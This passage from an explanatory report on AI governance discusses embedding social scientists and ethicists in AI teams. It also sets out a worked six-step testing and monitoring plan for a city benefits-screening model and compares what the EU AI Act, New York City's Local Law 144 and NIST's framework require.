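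These results suggest that a social scientist could do more good by improving the phone company's data than by teaching its engineers about bias. But the experiment couldn't test the main contribution social scientists are supposed to make, because nobody had to decide whether to build the model at all, and the label was a standardized test score, which measures math ability much better than calls per hour measures good work.

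Nobody appears to have randomly assigned social scientists to some AI teams and compared the deployed systems with those of other teams, so there is almost no causal evidence that adding social scientists improves deployed systems. Social Science Space's *Why Social Science?* (2024) calls for social scientists to work "on equitable footing" with engineers, but supports this with examples of failed AI systems instead of comparisons between teams. Simply comparing companies that do and don't hire social scientists wouldn't settle the question, because those that hire them may already be more careful.

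### Hiring philosophers and cutting ethics teams

A growing number of AI labs have nevertheless recruited philosophers, according to *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026). Some help decide how a model should behave. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 paper calling for social scientists in AI safety, later joined Anthropic and led work on the character of its Claude models.

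BenLurkin's *Why big AI labs are hiring more philosophers* (2026), a forum post that reproduces a summary of reporting by The Economist, gives other examples of what philosophy could contribute. Socratic questioning might make models less quick to agree with users, and training them to recognize how little they know might make them less overconfident. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, credits such efforts with an industry-wide decline in invented answers. The post includes no measurements that separate this effect from the effects of better training data and methods.

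A philosopher who helps define a model's norms joins early and, unlike most ethics staff, can influence training directly. But this job doesn't include watching how a caseworker or recruiter uses the model. Other companies employ social scientists for that. MIT Sloan Management Review profiles Elizabeth Anne Watkins of Intel Labs, who studies the concerns of technicians in chip factories so that new AI systems serve them better. A company that hired only philosophers could build a model with admirable norms without checking what people used it for at work.

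These jobs can also disappear. In December 2020, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a research paper about the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned. Twitter cut most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members at its peak. Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI to write rules, but had fewer people to help product teams apply them.

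### Is it ethics washing?

Critics say that companies hire ethicists to look responsible and avoid regulation, a practice they call ethics washing. McLennan and colleagues want companies to hire more ethicists, but they take this risk seriously. They expect companies to ignore ethical concerns that conflict directly with profit, and think that regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary. Schiff and colleagues prefer a more charitable reading. A company consists of groups with different aims, so the same ethics program can be a sincere effort for some managers and good publicity for others.

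Motives are hard to establish, but one can check whether ethics staff ever changed a product to the company's disadvantage. Twitter's team did so after users complained that the site's automatic photo cropping favored white faces. The team tested the cropping and found a modest preference for white people over Black people and for women over men. It concluded that users should decide how to crop their own pictures, and in 2021 Twitter largely stopped cropping them automatically.

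Some review panels have also turned down business. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had rejected a financial firm's proposal to use AI in lending decisions, after weeks of internal discussion about race and gender bias. Reuters also reported that Microsoft had restricted software that imitates voices, and that IBM had refused a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system. In each case, a panel of executives or other leaders made the decision.

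The influence of Microsoft's ethics and society team is more disputed. Team members warned that an image generator could harm artists by copying their styles, and proposed safeguards such as blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that the company released the tool in test countries without any of these safeguards. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the concerns.

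These cases show that ethics staff can make a difference, but not how often they do, because the public hears about refusals mainly when companies choose to discuss them. The cases also show the value of formal authority, since the panels could say no while Microsoft's team could only recommend. Twitter's team got its way, but that didn't protect the team when a new owner took over 18 months later.

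### A job description

McLennan and colleagues deliberately avoid giving embedded ethicists the job of governing development, because they think engineers will speak more openly to someone who isn't policing them. This is a reason not to give embedded researchers a veto. The STIR studies support the concern, as some scientists were reluctant to take part when they expected someone who would enforce unhelpful rules. But the interviews in companies show that advice can be ignored when nobody has to follow it.

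The phone company could deal with both problems by separating the two jobs. The researcher would work with the team and could refer a dispute to a review board, and only the board could stop the release. Her job description might include these terms:

| Term | At the phone company |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Interview managers, agents and applicants before anyone chooses a label. Define good work together with the engineers. Observe how recruiters use the scores after launch. |
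| Time | Full-time from planning through the first year of use, including paid time for explaining each profession's findings to the other. |
| Access | Team meetings, training data, records of how the company assigns calls, current agents and rejected applicants. |
| Sign-off | The team needs her signature on the label's definition and the testing plan. If she refuses, she gives written reasons and the project goes to the board. |
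| Escalation | She can contact the board without the product manager's permission. It replies in writing within ten working days and can delay or stop the release. |
| Protection | The product manager doesn't decide her pay or whether she keeps her job. She can publish her findings once the company has removed trade secrets and personal data. |

The board would need members who don't benefit from an early launch, including someone from outside the company and a representative of the agents. It would also need release criteria set in advance, because otherwise the outcome of every refusal would depend on who had more influence at the time.

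The researcher needs training in the methods she uses, since Willem and colleagues warn that untrained people will use them badly. She must also understand machine learning well enough to ask how a label entered the data or why a cutoff was set where it is. Social scientists in the STIR program worked hard at this kind of learning. One took a graduate physics course, and another learned to run genetics experiments, which earned the laboratory's trust and helped her ask better questions. At the phone company, the researcher would have to give the engineers specific findings in time for their decisions, instead of a long account of inequality after the launch.

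The engineers need new skills too. They should be able to explain in plain language what their label leaves out, record the alternatives they rejected, and judge whether an interview finding is a reason to check the data. Their manager should schedule time for these checks.

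## Which tests should a system pass, and which does the law require?

No current law requires all the tests a city would need to show that its benefits model is both robust and sound. The EU AI Act comes closest, but its rules for systems that screen benefit claims or job applicants don't apply until December 2027. New York City already requires a bias audit for some hiring software, but it doesn't require any particular result.

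### Six steps for a benefits model

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications for housing benefit a year, 700 of them from ineligible people. Its caseworkers flag 1,000 applications for investigation, 350 of them correctly. They therefore find half of the ineligible applicants and wrongly flag 650 eligible ones, or 7% of everyone eligible. The city hopes a model can do better. Before training one, the city writes down the standard for each step and who will decide whether the model has met it.

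| Step | Standard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the aim and the label | No simpler remedy would work as well, and new investigators agree with at least 90% of past findings in each group | Head of benefits, with the embedded researcher's signature |
| Measure results by group | The model wrongly flags fewer than 6% of eligible people in every group, and at least 40% of all flags are correct | Testing manager, who works outside the engineering team |
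| Repeat the tests under plausible changes | The model still meets both standards, or the city records the conditions in which it doesn't | Testing manager |
| Run a pilot beside the caseworkers | At least as many correct flags as the caseworkers, and a quarter fewer wrong ones | Chair of the review board |
| Measure outcomes for people | In no group do eligible people wait longer or withdraw more often | Chair of the review board |
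| Monitor the model in use | Suspend it if it wrongly flags more than 7% of eligible people in any group | Head of benefits suspends it, and only the board can restart it |

The city first tries a clearer income form on a few hundred applicants, because many mistakes may come from the confusing current one. The project can end there, at little cost, if this makes errors rare. Otherwise, new investigators recheck 200 past cases from each group without seeing the original findings. Agreement in 90% of cases would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for each group. Both sets of investigators could share a prejudice, so the researcher also reviews some of the files with claimants' representatives.

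For the second step, the city uses ordinary recent applications instead of files that caseworkers found suspicious. Suppose the model wrongly flags 4% of the 600 eligible people tested in one group. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the true rate is probably below 6% and the model passes. If the city had tested only 150 eligible people in the group, the true rate could be as high as 7%, and the model would fail for lack of evidence until the city collected more data. Setting a ceiling for every group also prevents leveling down, because the city can't meet it by wrongly flagging more people in the group that was better off.

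Suppose the model flags 800 of the 10,000 applications and half of the flags are correct. It then finds 57% of ineligible applicants and wrongly flags 4.3% of eligible ones. The third step includes checking what happens if the share of ineligible applicants changes but these two rates stay the same.

| Applicants who are ineligible | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
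|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 200 | 415 | 33% |
| 7% | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 14% | 800 | 370 | 68% |

The model meets the 40% standard only while at least 4.8% of applicants are ineligible, so the city records this as a condition of use. The testing manager also changes the records themselves, for example by adding typing errors, switching from weekly to monthly income, or imitating applicants whom an adviser has coached. No list of such changes will suit every system. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the relevant ones depend on the system's purpose, data and model type.

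In the pilot, caseworkers screen 5,000 applications as usual over six months, and the model scores the same applications without showing anyone the results. Investigators then check every application that the caseworkers or the model flagged, without knowing which flagged it.

| | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 175 | 325 |
| Model | 200 | 200 |
| Both (included in the rows above) | 100 | 50 |

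The model made 125 fewer wrong flags than the caseworkers, which is far more than chance would explain. Its lead in correct flags is less certain, plausibly anywhere from about zero to 50, but the model only has to match the caseworkers there. Amsterdam couldn't make this comparison because its model replaced the old screening during the pilot.

Investigators also check a random 500 of the 4,250 unflagged applications, using records the city already holds so that payments aren't delayed. If 9 of the 500 are ineligible, about 77 of the 4,250 probably are. Without this sample, the next model would be trained only on people whom someone had already suspected.

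A silent pilot can't show how caseworkers will react to the model's flags, so in the fifth step the city gives the flags to half of its caseworker teams, chosen at random. It then compares the two groups of teams on how long eligible applicants wait for their money, how many withdraw or fall behind on rent, and how many win appeals. This also protects against self-fulfilling predictions, because a model that seemed accurate but left applicants worse off would fail.

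After launch, the city checks each month how many of the last 700 eligible applicants in each group the model wrongly flagged. It suspends the model if a group's count is above 49, or 7%. Caseworkers wrongly flag 7%, so above that rate applicants would be better off with the old process. At any one check, this rule would almost never suspend a model with a true rate of 4%, and it would have a more than 95% chance of suspending one whose rate had risen to 9%.

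A small group might take six months to produce 700 eligible applicants, which is too slow to detect a sudden failure. The city therefore also suspends the model if it flags more than 30 applications in a week, about twice the usual number. This would catch an error such as the software reading monthly income as weekly.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

An organization can run tests like these and still ignore the results. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare the development of AI with well-known accidents and corporate failures. They argue that safety belongs to a whole system of people, machines and organizations, so a model's good scores can't establish that the system is safe. In many of the cases they discuss, someone knew about the danger beforehand.

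A stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's own risk staff showed that its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. A city could do the same by raising its 6% ceiling to 8% after the model scored 7%. Writing the standards down in advance means that anyone who changes them has to do so openly, though it doesn't prevent the change.

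Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX 8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the passenger plane differed in important ways that the company didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A vendor that gives a city the results of tests done in another city is also relying on evidence from a different setting.

Organizations also rely too much on people to catch a machine's errors. After an Uber test vehicle killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim. People who only supervise a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening. A city therefore shouldn't treat the caseworkers' power to override as a safeguard until it has measured how often they correct wrong flags.

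A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but they couldn't stop the launch, and the shuttle exploded. Appointing an official critic may not help either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the team saw the role as an exercise. In their view, a concern changes the outcome when an organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. The suspension rule and the board's power to stop a release are both agreements of this kind.

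These cases can't show how often poor safety habits lead to disaster, because the paper selects organizations that failed. Most also involve sudden events that investigators could study afterward. An unjust benefits model can run for years without any such event, so routine counts of wrong flags matter even more.

Some AI companies have set rules in advance for releasing their own models. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI defines levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and commits to putting safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches one of them. But OpenAI sets the levels and judges the results itself, and tests for these dangers can't show whether a model treats job applicants or benefit claimants fairly.

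### The model, its use and its effect on society

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose evaluating AI at three levels: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society once it is widespread. They found that most existing safety evaluations covered only the first.

The city's second and third steps test the model, and its randomized comparison tests how people use it. Effects on society are harder to measure. For example, eligible people might hear about the investigations and decide not to apply. The city would have to look for them through surveys or local advice centers, because they would never appear in its records. If many cities bought the same model, someone would also have to check whether it was excluding the same people everywhere.

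The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tried testing at several levels in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks an application's claimed capabilities, red teaming is an attempt to make it fail, and field testing studies how people normally use it. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip.

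NIST (2025) published example scores for validity and reliability for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score matches the highest of the other three. If NIST had run only the model tests, the trip planner would have looked almost free of risk. The TV guide got its worst score with ordinary users, and the meal planner got its worst on fixed prompts. In field testing, users also rated risk differently from trained annotators. Users gave the TV guide 5.0 and the meal planner 2.0, while annotators gave both 3.6.

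The pilot is better evidence that such testing is possible than that these scores are right. The model test used eight prompts for the meal planner and only three for the TV guide. In 111 of 741 answers, annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. NIST waited until after the testing to decide which questions measured validity, although it plans to do this earlier in future. The scores don't include a margin of error, so *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) advises using such scores to describe AI systems instead of ranking them. None of the three tests measured effects on society, and the published scores don't measure fairness.

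### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act gives duties to providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. A city that builds its own benefits model is both. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and screening job applicants.

The Act's requirements for these uses were due to apply in August 2026. That summer, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, saying that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

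Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, includes these requirements for high-risk systems:

- **Article 9:** Providers must test a system before release against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance.
- **Article 10:** Providers must record what they assume their data measure, use sufficiently representative data, and look for and reduce biases that could lead to discrimination.
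- **Article 15:** Systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives. If they keep learning after release, providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.
- **Article 26:** Deployers must monitor a system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it may present a risk as the Act defines it.
- **Article 27:** Before first use, public bodies and some private ones must assess who could be harmed and how, and plan for oversight and complaints. They must send the results to a regulator.

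The Act lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to AI systems that aren't high-risk.

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonized standards. Companies that follow one are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission first asked for these standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one. The first standard, on quality management, was published in October 2026. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026), a draft standard on bias opened for public comment the same month and will effectively determine what counts as fair under Article 10. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow, and the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to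 make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Other laws already apply. Napolitano notes that in 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equality regulator both found Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminatory.

### Complying and still failing

The original benefits model wrongly flagged 10% of eligible people in group A and 40% in group B, but its flags were equally reliable for both groups. The Act doesn't say which of these measures matters. A city could choose reliability, report that it had found no bias, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. For most Annex III uses, including this one, providers check their own compliance before launch. A regulator could still object later, but by then eligible people might have waited months for their money.

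A bad label could also remain in use under the Act. The developers of the health-care algorithm could have met part of Article 10 by recording their assumption that spending measures medical need. An auditor could then have challenged that assumption, but the Act doesn't specify how anyone must test it.

A fragile system could pass because its provider chooses the tests. A city might test for typing errors and cyberattacks but never test how its system handles a new income form. It might also retrain its model once a year and argue that the model doesn't "continue to learn," so the rule on feedback loops in Article 15 doesn't apply. Article 10 partly closes this gap by requiring providers to check for bias, especially when a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

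*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act is written as if an organization will always build the system. The paper's compliance toolkit has teams justify using AI and plan how they would stop using it. Article 27 requires a city to describe possible harms, but not to consult claimants or compare the model with a clearer claim form. The Act also doesn't determine what happens to people who are correctly flagged, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the penalties caused much of the harm.

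### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

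An audit can also miss discrimination that occurs elsewhere in the hiring process. The phone company's model recommended equal shares of two groups, so an audit of its recommendations would give a ratio of 1 and miss the gap that recruiters introduced afterward. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, but the pymetrics study showed that pooling can hide large gaps for individual positions. The audit also doesn't test whether the software predicts good work or still functions when the applicants change.

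Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, since they may not use such software or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. Outsiders can't tell compliance from evasion, which is itself a weakness. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

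Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers more of the six steps than either law, but it is voluntary. It lists validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness as features of trustworthy AI, and says that improving each one separately doesn't make a system trustworthy. It also says to expect trade-offs between them. For example, when data are scarce, some methods of protecting privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect fairness. The framework says organizations should resolve such conflicts openly and give reasons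 that suit the setting, but it doesn't say how to resolve them.

It also recommends involving people from different disciplines and backgrounds, including some who didn't build the system. In a survey for *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), 81% of 128 respondents agreed that robustness audits should involve relevant expertise from several disciplines, though this doesn't show that such audits find more problems.

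| Step | EU AI Act (from December 2027 for Annex III) | Local Law 144 | NIST framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify aim and label | Record assumptions about the data | Not required | State the purpose and decide whether to proceed |
| Results by group | Look for and reduce bias, with no set measure | Publish impact ratios, with no minimum | Evaluate fairness and record the results |
| Plausible changes | "Appropriate" robustness | Not required | Record where results may not apply |
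| Pilot beside people | Allowed but not required | Not required | Test in conditions like those of actual use |
| Outcomes for people | Some deployers predict harms before first use | Not required | Collect feedback from users and communities |
| Monitor and stop | Monitor, and suspend if there is a risk | Repeat the audit every year | Monitor and be able to switch the system off |

### Is this too slow and expensive?

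*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus mostly allowed more time instead of fixing this. The six steps would add more work. They could take two years, and the delay would harm some people. In the example, the caseworkers wrongly flag 650 people a year and the model would wrongly flag 400, so each year spent testing a model this good means 250 avoidable investigations.

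This objection is serious when the model is better than the existing process, but the city can only find out whether it is better by testing it. Amsterdam's model looked better than caseworkers until the pilot, and launching it without one would have led to more investigations for no benefit. Compensation for the childcare benefits scandal has cost the Dutch government far more than a pilot would.

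Organizations under time pressure also tend to cut the wrong things. Kroll and colleagues write that the US Navy left safety-critical work out of an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to return it to service sooner. The Scorpion sank in 1968 with everyone aboard, though experts still disagree about the cause.

The city can save time by doing the quickest tests first. A trial of a new form takes a few weeks and might make the model unnecessary. After the pilot, the city could also launch the model in one district and keep measuring outcomes there. A tool that only sorts incoming mail wouldn't need a randomized comparison.

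Some of the cost of regulation comes from bad timing. A company that has to comply before the standards exist may pay lawyers to guess what the standards will require, which doesn't protect anyone. Small towns may also have too few applicants to test a system quickly. A town with 300 applications a year would need more than two years to collect 700 eligible applicants, even if it treated them all as one group. It could pool its tests with other towns that use the same form and model, or keep relying on its caseworkers.
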